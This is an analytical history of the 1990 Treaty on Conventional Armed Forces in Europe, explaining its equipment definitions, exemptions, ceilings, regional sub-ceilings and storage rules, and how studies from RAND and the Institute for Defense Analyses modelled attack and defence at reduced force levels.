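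The State Department's analysis for the US Senate, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, explains an odd exception. Up to 100 Soviet Mi-24s of two particular versions do not count if they are equipped for reconnaissance, spotting targets or sampling for chemical, biological or radiological contamination. This exempts aircraft by mission, which NATO had refused to do for interceptors, but the limit of 100 meant the exemption could not be used to keep ever more helicopters out of the count.

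The Pact also wanted a ceiling on all troops. NATO refused because it feared that Moscow would use the ceiling to restrict the reservists and reinforcements that Western Europe would rely on for its defense in a war. Bush's offer covered only American and Soviet troops stationed outside their own countries, with a limit of 275,000 each. Moscow wanted a limit of 325,000 on all the foreign-stationed troops of each alliance. NATO had over 400,000 American, British, French and other allied troops in West Germany, so the Soviet proposal would have forced it to reduce its front-line forces.

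The revolutions in Eastern Europe then made Bush's troop ceiling unnecessary. *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, explains that so many Soviet and American troops were leaving that the ceiling became needlessly high, and the negotiators turned to limiting weapons alone. They also had no good way to check a limit on troops. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators thought counting weapons would be hard but counting people might be impossible, especially while armies were reorganising or growing fast. Nobody had settled whether to include reservists, naval infantry or soldiers passing through.

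When they signed the treaty, the states promised not to increase their peacetime troop strength while talks continued, and Germany promised to limit its forces to 370,000. In 1992, those talks produced a separate agreement on manpower, the CFE 1A Concluding Act, which Harahan and Kuhn reprint in an appendix to *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*.

### Definitions that an inspector can use

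Even a simple word like "tank" needed a definition. The Heritage Foundation noted that when the two sides compared figures in 1989, the Soviets counted the American Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, as a tank but left their own infantry fighting vehicles out of the tank total.

Article II of the treaty first describes a battle tank in general terms. It is a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at its target. It moves well across country, has strong protection, and is not primarily a troop carrier. Then come the measurements:

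- it runs on tracks;
- it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen;
- its gun has a calibre of at least 75 mm and can turn through a full circle.

Infantry fighting vehicles do not count as tanks, whatever guns they have, because their main purpose is to carry troops. "Unladen" means without ammunition, fuel, crew, spare parts or removable armour, so an owner cannot change a vehicle's category by emptying it before an inspection. The definition's final sentence adds any new wheeled vehicle that meets the other criteria. The negotiators wrote it with one vehicle in mind, the Italian Centauro, which was then in development.

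If the general description and the measurements conflict, the general description takes precedence. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which includes the State Department's analysis of Article II, explains why. A future army might build a vehicle that does a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun. The parties could change the measurements in the Joint Consultative Group, where every state has a seat, but the group decides by consensus, so the state that built the vehicle could block the change.

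The negotiators invented the term "armoured combat vehicle", which covers three classes. An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and usually has a weapon smaller than 20 mm. An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also carries a squad, but it has a cannon of at least 20 mm and normally lets the soldiers fire from inside. A heavy armament combat vehicle has a gun of at least 75 mm, weighs at least 6 tonnes, and meets none of the other definitions.

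Each alliance may have 30,000 of these vehicles. At most 18,000 may belong to the two more heavily armed classes, and at most 1,500 may be heavy armament combat vehicles. According to the State Department, these sub-limits reduce the offensive potential of mechanised units by capping the vehicles that fight alongside tanks. The limit of 1,500 also closes a gap in the tank definition. A 16-tonne tracked vehicle with a 105 mm gun would be close to a tank but would not count as one. It would count as a heavy armament combat vehicle, so the limit would restrict how many an alliance could have.

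Artillery means guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm or more. The threshold greatly affected the totals. The Pact's published figures for January 1989 had included guns from 75 mm and mortars from 50 mm. In July the White House put the artillery ceiling between 16,500 and 24,000, depending on the definition. The negotiators settled on 20,000, close to the 20,620 pieces NATO declared at signature.

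Future guns that fire directly at their targets, such as anti-tank guns, also count as artillery if they can fire effectively at targets out of sight. The negotiators left out an existing Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun because it was inaccurate against such targets. The exclusion fits the treaty's purpose, since the gun is mainly used to stop tanks, although the White House document describes it as a compromise.

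In practice, inspectors would seldom need to measure anything, because a protocol lists every existing type by name, and the governments exchanged photographs and technical data for the limited types. The lists cover 24 types of tank, 55 of combat aircraft, 17 of attack helicopter, more than 50 of armoured combat vehicle and more than 100 of artillery. When a state brings a new type into service, it must notify the others, and the parties must update the list within 60 days. They can do this without amending the treaty. If a state fails to report a new type, others can demand an explanation in the Joint Consultative Group, but the group cannot force a finding on an unwilling member, so the other states would ultimately have to decide for themselves how to respond.

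### Exemptions and look-alikes

Article III starts from a broad rule. Any weapon in the area that meets one of the five definitions counts, whichever service owns it, unless it falls under one of seven exceptions. A state does not have to count weapons that are:

- still in manufacture or manufacturing tests;
- only for research and development;
- in historical collections;
- out of service and awaiting disposal;
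- awaiting export;
- armoured combat vehicles or multi-purpose attack helicopters with internal security forces;
- crossing the area for no more than seven days.

Most of these are harmless in small numbers but dangerous in large ones, so a state may use them only in line with its "normal practices". The State Department gave the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declared 500, which the other states could treat as a violation. If others ask, a state must also explain an unusually high number in the Joint Consultative Group, but only once it has appeared in more than two annual reports in a row, so no explanation is due until the third report.

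Some exceptions have numerical limits. A state may exempt up to 250 decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal, or one percent of its holdings if that is more. Internal security forces may keep up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles outside the count, but any tanks and artillery they have count in full. The Soviet Union soon disputed whether weapons held by its naval infantry and coastal defence forces counted, which delayed ratification by several months.

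Look-alikes were harder to deal with. These are vehicles built on the chassis of a troop carrier but used for other jobs, and they can look almost identical to it from outside. The American M-113 alone had 21 such variants. The treaty does not limit a look-alike if it has no gun of 20 mm or more and is built so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. An inspector may have to look inside to tell whether a vehicle is limited. States must still report unlimited look-alikes so that inspectors can identify them, except for armoured ambulances, which have special status under the Geneva Conventions.

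### The ceilings

Article IV sets the ceilings for each "group of states parties", the treaty's term for each of the two blocs. The negotiators defined the groups by listing countries, without making either alliance a party. This proved useful because the Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, before the treaty came into force.

Article VI, the "sufficiency rule", limits any single state to about one third of the equipment allowed to both groups together. The last column of the table shows what would remain for Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania if the Soviet Union took its full allowance.

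| Treaty-limited equipment | Each group | Any single state | Single state's share of both groups' total | Left for the other five Eastern states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33% | 6,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 10,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 34% | 6,300 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 38% | 1,650 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 38% | 500 |

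The rule applied to everyone but affected only the Soviet Union, which had exceeded all of these limits except the one for helicopters. The White House said the rule constrained Soviet forces more than any other provision. It also shows that the Soviets bargained hardest over aircraft. An exact third would have been 4,533 aircraft, but Baker and Shevardnadze agreed on about 600 more.

The combined totals, such as 40,000 tanks, appear only in the preamble. The negotiators had planned to make these totals binding but realized that one extra tank anywhere in Europe would then put all 22 governments in breach. Instead, each government is responsible for its own share of its group's ceiling. The treaty also sets lower limits for particular regions and for active units, which keep their equipment ready for use.

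### Bridges

Article XI limits each group to 740 armoured vehicle launched bridges in active units, although they are not weapons. Each is an armoured vehicle that carries a bridge, lays it across a gap and picks it up again. The vehicle counts towards the limit even if its bridge is somewhere else.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, which also covers the two articles after it, gives the State Department's reasoning. These bridges speed up a large offensive by letting an attacking force cross streams and gullies quickly, so capping them limits the potential for surprise attack. A defender can often prepare crossings in advance or use existing bridges on its own territory, while an attacker has to expect that the defender will have blown up the bridges ahead. Like the assault-crossing troops in Gorbachev's 1988 cuts, mobile bridges are an attack-enabling component. There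 are few of them, and without them thousands of tanks may be unable to cross a ditch.

But the negotiators wrote a weak limit. A group can own any number of these vehicles if it keeps the extra ones in designated storage sites and gives 42 days' notice before taking them out, with exceptions. The treaty also does not divide the 740 among a group's members, so no single state can formally be held responsible if the group exceeds it. The State Department explained that bridges did not have "the same level of importance" as the five main categories. The definition also omits pontoon bridges and ferries, which an army would need far more at a wide river like the Weser or the Rhine than a vehicle that can span a gully.

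### Four tests for choosing what to limit

The negotiators did not write down a rule for choosing these categories. Looking at what they included and what they left out, though, they seem to have applied four tests:

- **Needed for attack:** an offensive fails, or slows down badly, without it.
- **Less needed for defence:** a defender can manage with fewer, or can use something else.
- **Countable:** inspectors can find it, recognise it and agree on the number.
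- **Hard to replace:** an attacker cannot quickly build more, bring more in or convert something else.

The tests explain several omissions. Infantry anti-tank missiles were easy to omit because they are most useful to defenders. Soldiers are essential to any attack, but negotiators could not agree on how to count them. An offensive also needs trucks, but the Pact planned to take tens of thousands from the civilian economy, so limiting army trucks would have achieved little.

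Negotiators left out some other weapons for political reasons. Defense & Disarmament Alternatives (1989) reported that Jonathan Dean's 1988 plan included short-range surface-to-surface missiles as a sixth category. These missiles would have helped an attacker, and inspectors could have counted them. But many could carry nuclear warheads, and NATO refused to negotiate on short-range nuclear forces until conventional reductions had begun.

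None of the chosen categories passes all four tests, but tanks come closest. The breakthrough and the pursuit both depend on them, they are large and distinctive, and factories would need a long time to replace several thousand. They do worst on the defence test, because defenders also use tanks to counter-attack.

The same problem applies to artillery, probably more strongly. Attackers need guns to break through a defended line, but defenders need them just as much to hit the columns that attackers must mass in the open. The argument for limiting artillery therefore rests mostly on the size of the Soviet lead.

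Armoured combat vehicles are the hardest of the five to count because the category includes the most varied equipment, there are many look-alikes, and police forces legally own some of them.

A fighter based beyond the Urals or in the United States can reach Europe within a day or so, while a tank that has left Europe needs weeks to return by rail or sea. The treaty has no regional limits on aircraft or helicopters because, according to the State Department, their mobility made such limits extremely difficult to implement and verify. Mobility also weakens the overall ceiling, because the number of aircraft in Europe on the day of an inspection is a poor guide to the number a week into a war.

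Attack helicopters can also fly in, although not as far. They pose another problem because a helicopter covered by the limits may differ from one that isn't only in its weapons and aiming system. A state that removes this equipment still has the airframe and the crew, and it may be able to put the equipment back.

Mobile bridges do better than any of the weapons on defence, but they fail on replacement because the treaty allows an unlimited reserve.

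### Defenders need tanks too

The obvious objection to this approach is that there is no such thing as an offensive weapon. NATO's own strategy supports it. In May 1989 NATO's leaders said that their conventional forces had to confront an aggressor immediately, as far forward as possible, and compel it to withdraw. Forces that can drive an invader back across a border can usually advance into the invader's territory as well.

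That is correct about individual weapons, and no one in Vienna found a tank that can only defend. But a limit on tanks can still work if having fewer of them hurts an attacker more than a defender, and there are two reasons to expect that it would.

First, a defender has substitutes that the treaty does not limit: anti-tank missiles, mines, obstacles and prepared positions. These help an attacker much less, because it has to move across open ground under fire. It can carry anti-tank missiles forward, but has to leave its minefields and prepared positions behind.

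Second, the cuts were unequal. By NATO's 1989 figures, a ceiling of 20,000 tanks per side would have left NATO with 90 percent of its tanks and the Pact with 39 percent. The Pact would have lost mostly the tanks it had left over after matching NATO along the front, which were the ones it could mass for a breakthrough.

So "offensive" describes the size of a force relative to its opponent at least as much as the kind of weapon in it. A state with 20,000 tanks is much more threatening to a neighbour with 5,000 than to one with 20,000. The argument depends on the defender actually buying missiles and preparing its positions, and it is weaker for an army that must hold a long border with few troops, which was NATO's worry throughout the 1980s. It also doesn't establish a particular limit. The negotiators chose 20,000 tanks because it was slightly below what NATO already had, without any calculation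 showing that an attack would become impossible at that level.

The governments seem to have understood that limiting the number of weapons would not by itself determine what armies were for. In a separate political statement, the *Joint Declaration of Twenty-Two States*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, they promised to keep only the military capabilities needed to prevent war and provide for effective defence. They also promised to "bear in mind the relationship between military capabilities and doctrines".

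American officials were inconsistent about how much the treaty would achieve. In the package the White House sent to the Senate in July 1991, Baker's report says the reductions will eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, while Bush's covering letter says only that they will limit it.

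## 1990: regional sub-ceilings, storage and warning time

The ceiling of 20,000 tanks covered everything from the Atlantic to the Urals, so it would have let a bloc station all of them along one border. Each alliance divided its total among its members. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands could have 5,243 tanks between them. If the Eastern states had massed their 20,000 in Poland and Czechoslovakia, they would have outnumbered those three countries by almost four to one without breaking the ceiling. American, British and French tanks would have narrowed the gap, but in a surprise attack only the ones already there would have helped.

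The negotiators therefore set sub-ceilings, which are smaller caps on the ground weapons in particular regions, and required both sides to put some weapons in storage. According to the White House, the sub-ceilings were meant to thin out the central front without letting forces build up on the flanks.

### What NATO proposed in 1989

NATO opened the talks with two proposals about where tanks could be, which the Heritage Foundation described that September. One would create three zones, each smaller than the last. In the smallest, the central zone, each alliance could have 8,000 of its 20,000 tanks. That zone covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on NATO's side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Warsaw Pact's.

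NATO also proposed that each alliance have no more than 3,200 tanks on foreign soil in Europe. The Soviet Union, the only Pact country with troops abroad, had roughly 10,800 tanks in Eastern Europe and would have had to withdraw about 7,600. NATO would have had to fit all the American, British and French tanks in West Germany under the same limit. By the end of June 1989 the Pact had accepted both kinds of limit in principle, but it wanted the limit on tanks abroad to be 4,500.

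The Pact also wanted stored weapons to count towards the zone and stationing limits, and NATO did not. The Pact's rule would have forced the United States to ship home most of the equipment it stored in West Germany for six divisions of reinforcements. The Soviets had less need for depots near the front because they could send tanks by rail. NATO also hoped its rule would encourage Moscow to store more of its own tanks, since tanks are easier to count in a depot than in an active division.

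The treaty kept NATO's central zone, but lowered its limit from 8,000 tanks to 7,500 and added Hungary on the Eastern side. Stored tanks do not count towards this limit.

The stationing limit disappeared, probably for the same reason as Bush's ceiling on troops abroad. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1991 report, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, the Soviets already planned by September 1990 to withdraw completely from Eastern and Central Europe.

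In its place, Article IV(5) forbids a state to station forces in another country without that country's agreement. The State Department pointed out that international law already required this. The rule is weak if a government wants foreign troops or cannot refuse them, but in 1990 most East European governments wanted Soviet troops to leave.

### Zones inside zones

The final treaty has four areas, each containing the one before it. The table gives the limits for each group of states parties on weapons in active units. "Middle" and "outer" are labels for convenience, since the treaty identifies the zones only by listing their territory.

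| Zone | Western territory | Eastern territory | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands | Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| Middle | Central zone plus Denmark, France, Italy, United Kingdom | Central zone plus the Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev military districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
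| Outer | Middle zone plus Portugal, Spain | Middle zone plus the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Whole area | Outer zone plus Greece, Iceland, Norway, Turkey | Outer zone plus Bulgaria, Romania and the Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus districts | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |

A tank in Poland counted towards all four limits. A group that filled the central zone with 7,500 active tanks could have 2,800 more in the rest of the middle zone, 1,500 in the rest of the outer zone and 4,700 beyond the outer zone. None of these limits applied until 40 months after the treaty came into force.

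A group that stays below its limit in the central zone can use the unused allowance further out. The Soviet Union insisted on a clause allowing this, Article IV(6), because it was bringing tanks home from Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and needed somewhere to put them. NATO then asked for a general rule covering all the zones, which became Article IV(5).

The clause let the Soviets keep more active tanks in their western districts. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had national shares totalling 4,000 tanks, so once Soviet forces had left, the Eastern group would be 3,500 below its central limit. The Soviets could make up that difference in their own western districts. Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put the resulting Soviet force there at 6,260 active tanks. Without the clause, it might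 have been limited to 2,800.

A group could not transfer unused tank allowance from the outer zones to the central zone. Even with no tanks in Spain or around Moscow, it could have no more than 7,500 active tanks in the central zone. This encouraged both sides to keep tanks away from the old dividing line, but it was less reassuring for Poland, which would have a large Soviet force just across its eastern border. The treaty limited the Kiev district to 2,250 tanks, including stored ones, but set no separate limit for the three districts closer to Poland.

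Soviet tanks could also lawfully return to the central zone if a host government agreed. If the three Eastern countries held their full 4,000 tanks, the limit of 7,500 left room for 3,500 Soviet ones, slightly more than the 3,200 NATO had once proposed for all tanks abroad. Under the same limit for the West, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands could hold 5,243 tanks, leaving 2,257 for their allies. The United States had a national share of 4,006 tanks in Europe, which helps explain why it cared so much about its depots.

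The Soviet withdrawal also made the central limit look lopsided to Moscow, because NATO would be allowed about twice as many tanks, armoured vehicles and guns there as the Eastern states would actually have. On 30 August 1990 the Soviets proposed cutting the tank limit to between 4,000 and 5,000. NATO refused, partly because it would have had to withdraw so much of its own force. Countries on the northern and southern edges of Europe also feared that Soviet forces would end up near their borders.

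### The flank limit

Article V deals with that fear by limiting the weapons in the flank zone, the part of the whole area outside the outer zone. The State Department's analysis in the Federation of American Scientists collection notes that without this limit, a group could in theory have put all its weapons there.

The flank limit comes from a subtraction. Counting stored tanks as well as active ones, a group can have 20,000 tanks in the whole area and 15,300 in the outer zone:

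20,000 − 15,300 = 4,700

The same method gives 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces. Counting only active tanks also gives 4,700 (16,500 minus 11,800), because the treaty normally requires storage sites to be inside the outer zone. The Soviets won an exception to store 400 tanks in the Odessa district and 600 in the southern part of the Leningrad district, on top of the 4,700.

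The limit was tight for the Soviet Union. Bulgaria and Romania had shares of 1,475 and 1,375 tanks, which left 1,850 active tanks for four Soviet districts stretching from the Arctic to the Caucasus. That was about a seventh of the Soviet total, and Russia later fought to change the limit.

A group can exceed the flank limit by sending temporary reinforcements of up to 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces. No more than a third can go to any one country, which limits each country to 153 extra tanks. This helps small countries most, since 153 more tanks would nearly double Norway's share of 170 but add only 8 percent to the Soviet Union's 1,850. The State Department said the one-third rule was meant to constrain Soviet forces.

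If a group is already at its overall ceiling, the reinforcements have to come from elsewhere in the area or, in the Soviet case, from the depots in Odessa and Leningrad. The sender and the recipient must both tell the other states by the time the deployment starts. The treaty does not specify how long a "temporary" deployment can last.

### Tanks behind fences

A group that has its full 20,000 tanks must keep at least 3,500 of them in designated permanent storage sites. The White House presented this as a way to make armies less ready to fight. The State Department's analysis of Article X, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same reason but adds that NATO designed the system to protect American stocks in Germany.

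Each storage site needs a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It can contain warehouses and workshops but no firing ranges or training areas, and only people who guard, run or maintain it are allowed there. The owner must give the other states the site's coordinates and the number of weapons of each type inside. Tanks stored anywhere else count as active.

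A fence that low would not stop a tank, but it lets inspectors see which tanks to count and leaves them only a few exits to watch. The fence also does little to keep crews away from their vehicles, and the State Department acknowledged that a country could build a storage site right next to an active unit.

To take tanks out of storage, a state must give all the other states 42 days' notice. It must specify the site they will leave, the number of each type, their destination, the purpose of the removal and the date of return. The tanks must be back within 42 days, unless they have gone to a factory for rebuilding. A group can have no more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured combat vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out at once, and these still count as stored. Article X does not require a gap between one removal and the next, so a group could keep 550 tanks out all year by staggering its notices.

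A separate allowance lets the owner remove weapons for maintenance without notice. For each category of weapon at each site, the limit is 10 percent, rounded up to an even number, or ten items, whichever is less. A site with 50 tanks can have six out, and a site with 100 or 500 can have ten.

The total therefore depends on how a group divides its stored tanks among sites. If it stores 3,500 tanks in seven sites of 500, it can have 70 out for maintenance; if it uses 35 sites of 100, it can have 350 out. But each site adds to the number of inspections that its owner must accept.

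### Massing 12,000 tanks

Suppose a bloc has all 20,000 of its tanks, with 16,500 in active units and 3,500 in 35 storage sites of 100 each. All the sites are in the central zone. The bloc could lawfully have this many tanks outside storage there:

| Source | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Active units | 7,500 |
| Removed from storage with 42 days' notice | 550 |
| Out for maintenance | 350 |
| Total | 8,400 |

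With seven large sites instead of 35, the total would be 8,120. The effective limit is therefore roughly 8 to 12 percent higher than the stated 7,500.

Now suppose the bloc wants 12,000 tanks in the central zone, 3,600 more than it has there. It could bring in active tanks from the rest of the outer zone, where it has 4,300, but it would then have 11,100 active tanks in the central zone, 3,600 over the limit. Because tanks in the central zone also count towards the middle zone, it would break that limit too, by at least 800. If it kept its stored tanks in storage and used 12,000 active tanks, it would also exceed the outer zone's limit of 11,800.

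Emptying the storage sites would still leave the bloc 1,000 tanks short. The sites would hold 2,600 tanks after the lawful removals, and adding those would bring the total to 11,000. Removing them would break the limit of 550 and, if the bloc moved quickly, the rule on notice. Tanks removed in breach of Article X also count as active, so the bloc would be 2,600 over the central limit.

Either way, the evidence would be thousands of extra tanks in the central zone and far fewer than declared at the bases or storage sites they came from. Other governments could also work out which state was responsible, because each state has to declare its maximum for each zone separately.

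This is an improvement on the 1980s, when the Pact could lawfully move any number of tanks towards the border and Western analysts had to guess why. Under the treaty, having 3,600 extra tanks in the central zone is a violation whatever the reason. Analysts might still argue about whether an attack was coming, but they could compare the number of tanks with a limit.

The zones are large, though, and a bloc can move tanks freely inside them. The central zone stretches from the North Sea to Hungary, and no sub-ceiling prevents a bloc from gathering all 7,500 of its active tanks on one short stretch of border.

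### How much warning the rules provide

Several parts of the treaty make a state wait before it can change its forces or leave:

| Lawful step | Notice to other states |
|---|---|
| Withdraw from the treaty | 150 days before |
| Change a country's maximum holdings | 90 days before |
| Take tanks out of storage | 42 days before |
| Send temporary reinforcements to the flanks | By the start of the deployment |
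| Take tanks out for maintenance | None |

The actual warning of a surprise attack would be the time between someone noticing an unannounced movement and the start of the attack, which might be only a few days. These figures don't measure that time, because a government planning a surprise attack would not announce 42 days ahead that it was emptying its depots. The notice rules help because they make an unannounced movement suspicious. If 300 tanks are missing from a depot that normally has 500, and the state has given no notice, maintenance cannot explain their absence.

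The Senate committee was much more optimistic. It expected that after the treaty, warning of any serious offensive would be "measured in months or years rather than days". This was a reasonable description of Europe in 1991, but the treaty was only partly responsible. The committee wrote that the changes in Eastern Europe had made a coordinated Warsaw Pact attack impossible, and that the main Western aim had become to make the Soviet departure legally binding. Once the Soviet army had gone home, it would need a long time to return in strength with or without the treaty, though the sub-ceilings made it harder to return unnoticed.

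The treaty's zones, limits on active units and storage rules do not apply to combat aircraft or attack helicopters. A bloc could base all 6,800 of its combat aircraft and all 2,000 of its attack helicopters in the central zone without breaking a sub-ceiling. These aircraft and helicopters could attack the depots on which American reinforcements depended. The treaty requires the depots' owners to disclose their coordinates, though the Soviets probably already knew where most of them were.

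Warning is also useless unless governments act on it. US Defense Secretary Richard Cheney told the committee that the treaty would help guarantee enough warning for NATO to respond by "reconstituting our own forces". That meant keeping fewer troops ready and rebuilding if the threat returned. The United States was planning to cut its army from 28 divisions to 18, and its presence in Europe from between five and six divisions to two. This made sense if the warning came months or years ahead. But it also meant that NATO would need more time to respond than before, and would have to start while the signs were still early and ambiguous.

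Governments find it hard to mobilise early because mobilisation is expensive and can look like preparation for an attack. If inspectors found 1,000 tanks over the limit in the central zone, the state responsible could call it an accounting error or a delayed exercise. The other governments would have to decide whether to call up reservists despite this explanation, and the sub-ceilings and storage rules don't oblige them to.

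## 1988 to 1993: did equal ceilings remove the ability to attack?

The treaty's ceilings were not based on any calculation of what an attack requires. Several American analysts tried to calculate this, some before the talks opened. They wanted to know whether either alliance could still win by attacking first if both reduced their forces to equal, lower levels.

Laurinda Rohn completed the research for RAND's *Conventional Forces in Europe* (1990) in December 1988, three months before the talks began. She found the debate confused because analysts measured the balance in many different ways and gave too little thought to stability. In her framework, stability depends on how far each side believes it could achieve its military aims in a war.

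As Lippert describes the study, Rohn compared the two sides at various force levels and rates of advance. She measured ground forces in armoured division equivalents, a unit that scores a force's weapons against those of a standard armoured division. She also assumed that each side would rate its opponent as stronger than the opponent rated itself.

That assumption matters for a treaty based on equal numbers. Suppose each side has the equivalent of 30 divisions but thinks the other has 36, or 1.2 times its own strength. Neither expects to win by attacking, which was the mandate's aim, but neither feels safe at parity, and each has a reason to ask for more. Exchanging data could narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates, but only for things that both agree to count.

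### Three to one with equal forces

Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989), in *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability*, another RAND study, used a simple model to estimate how far an attacker with equal forces could outnumber the defender in one place. The model divides the front into sectors and, unlike cruder calculations, includes reserves. In one version there are nine sectors and the defender, not knowing where the attack will come, spreads two-thirds of its force evenly and holds back the rest. The attacker holds back only a sixth. Suppose it also lets the defender outnumber it by three to two in the eight quiet sectors, and each side has 27 divisions:

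1. The defender puts 18 divisions in the line, two per sector, and keeps nine in reserve.
2. The attacker keeps 4.5 in reserve, which leaves 22.5.
3. It puts 1.33 in each quiet sector, or 10.7 in all.
4. The other 11.8 go to the ninth sector, where the defender has two.

The attacker's advantage there is almost six to one. If both sides then send all their reserves to that sector, the attacker has 16.3 divisions against the defender's 11, and the ratio drops to about 1.5 to one. The attacker therefore has to break through before the defender's reserves arrive.

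These ratios would be the same with 45 divisions on each side or with 18. But a thinner defence is worse off because the ground limits how many divisions can attack side by side, which this simple model leaves out. Divisions packed too closely get in each other's way and become an easy target for artillery. Davis and colleagues thought that a Soviet army making a main attack would average one division for every 12 to 20 km of front. If the whole front is 750 km long, each sector is about 83 km wide and has room for at most seven attacking divisions in the first line. The table adds that limit to the example.

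| Divisions on each side | Defenders in the attacked sector | Attackers available there | Attackers that fit in the first line | Ratio in the first assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 19.7 | 7 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 27 | 2 | 11.8 | 7 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 7 | 5.3 to 1 |

So equal cuts can make the first assault easier. After the cuts, the attacker has fewer divisions in reserve, but its first line is just as strong and faces fewer defenders.

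The attacker takes a risk in the eight sectors it has stripped, because the defender outnumbers it there and could counterattack. The risk is real only if the defender has troops that can advance. Davis and colleagues noted that an attacker facing a purely static defence could strip its quiet sectors with confidence. The attacker also has to gather almost 12 divisions opposite one sector without giving the defender time to react.

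Davis and colleagues then ran a computer simulation of a Pact attack with 18 divisions on each side. They left out air power and handicapped NATO with slow commanders and no prepared positions. When NATO tried to hold the border everywhere, the Pact broke through at once, crossed the Rhine in about a week and reached the Low Countries within about three. When NATO moved one extra division to the threatened sector before the attack, it lost ground for two weeks and then held. It also held when it fell back to the Weser River, delaying the Pact on the way. With 27 or more divisions on each side, NATO stopped the attack at or east of the Weser even with the original handicaps.

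Whether NATO kept most of West Germany depended on one division out of 18. That supports the case for early warning, but it also means a small error in the assumptions could reverse the result.

The simulation also gave both sides equal forces on the first day of the war. Equal ceilings do not guarantee this, because the treaty does not limit how fast a state can call up its reservists. Davis and colleagues calculated that if the Pact mobilised faster and attacked with a 1.5 to 1 lead, it could reach a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 in three or four sectors, compared with one or two sectors at parity.

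### Does a front need a minimum force?

Many NATO officers believed that a front of a given length needs a minimum number of defenders, however small the attacking army. The usual rule was one division for every 25 to 30 km. NATO thought it was already close to this minimum "force-to-space ratio", which gave it a reason to resist deep cuts.

The rule was less precise than it sounded. Davis and colleagues had seen serious estimates of both 15 and 45 divisions for the same region, mainly because analysts disagreed about how much of the border an army could attack across. Their own illustrative estimate assumed that 60 percent of a 750 km front was usable, or 450 km. At one division per 25 km, that requires 18 divisions. Adding 50 percent for reserves brings the total to 27 divisions, with about 8,100 tanks.

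Biddle, Gray and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research centre, asked in *Defense at Low Force Levels* (1991) whether a minimum exists at all. They described an invasion as a race in which the attacker tries to break through at one point while the defender rushes reserves there. They wrote equations for the race, tested them in JANUS, a detailed combat simulation, and built a model of a whole campaign. The model searches for each side's best strategy. The defender chooses how deep to place its positions, how much to hold in reserve, when to withdraw and how much to counterattack, and the attacker chooses its speed. The result is how much ground the attacker still holds at the end.

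They found that as equal forces shrank, the attacker gained more ground, but only gradually and with no threshold. When forces became very small, the attacker's gains fell because it had too few troops to hold what it took.

This result depended on the defender changing how it fought. A thin defence did best with deeper positions, larger reserves, earlier withdrawals and more counterattacks against the attacker's flanks. When Biddle and colleagues restricted the defender to initial positions no more than 10 km deep, a depth that suited a large army, its defence collapsed once it had fewer than about 40,000 armoured vehicles or their equivalent on an 850 km front. They estimated that the treaty would leave NATO with about 37,000. NATO already planned to fight in a zone 40 to 70 km deep behind its covering forces, so the collapse was not a forecast. But it suggests that the supposed minimum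 comes from assuming that a smaller army will keep fighting like a large one.

The model gave these results for Central Europe when both sides fought as well as they could:

| Forces | Ground the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| 1988 levels, with the Pact ahead by about 1.65 to one | 72 km |
| Both sides at the treaty limits | 31 km |
| Both sides at half the limits | 54 km |
| Both sides at a quarter of the limits | 52 km |
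| Soviet Union alone against NATO, both at their limits | 3 km |
| Soviet Union alone against NATO, both at a quarter of their limits | 8 km |
| Soviet Union alone at its limit, NATO at half | 116 km |

The treaty would thin NATO's defence slightly but remove the Pact's lead, which would have a much larger effect. Further equal cuts would undo part of the gain.

The exact distances deserve little trust. JANUS is a simulation, so the tests compared one model with another, and real armies do not find the best tactics by searching through every option. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*, a review of analysts' methods, warned that both simple force counts and combat models produce highly uncertain results. The difference between 54 and 52 km is therefore meaningless, but the fall from 72 to 31 km is more believable because it follows from the loss of a large numerical lead.

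Biddle and colleagues also tested the value of warning. In their standard case, the defender's reserves start to move four hours after the attack begins. If they start 36 hours before it, thinning the defence makes almost no difference over a wide range of force levels. But the reserves can only move early if the defender knows where the attack will come. Biddle and colleagues doubted that a defender could count on knowing this, since an attacker could switch its leading units to another route in less than 36 hours. The treaty's notice rules can help reveal that forces are gathering, but not which sector they will attack.

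Fortifications helped less than their designers hoped, for a similar reason. Minefields and prepared positions roughly tripled the attacker's losses at a fixed speed, but they did not cut its gains to a third, because the attacker slowed down and cleared a path. With 20,000 vehicles on each side, the attacker's best speed fell from 1.6 to 0.9 km an hour. The slower advance still gave the defender more time to bring up reserves.

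### Defending with forces that can attack

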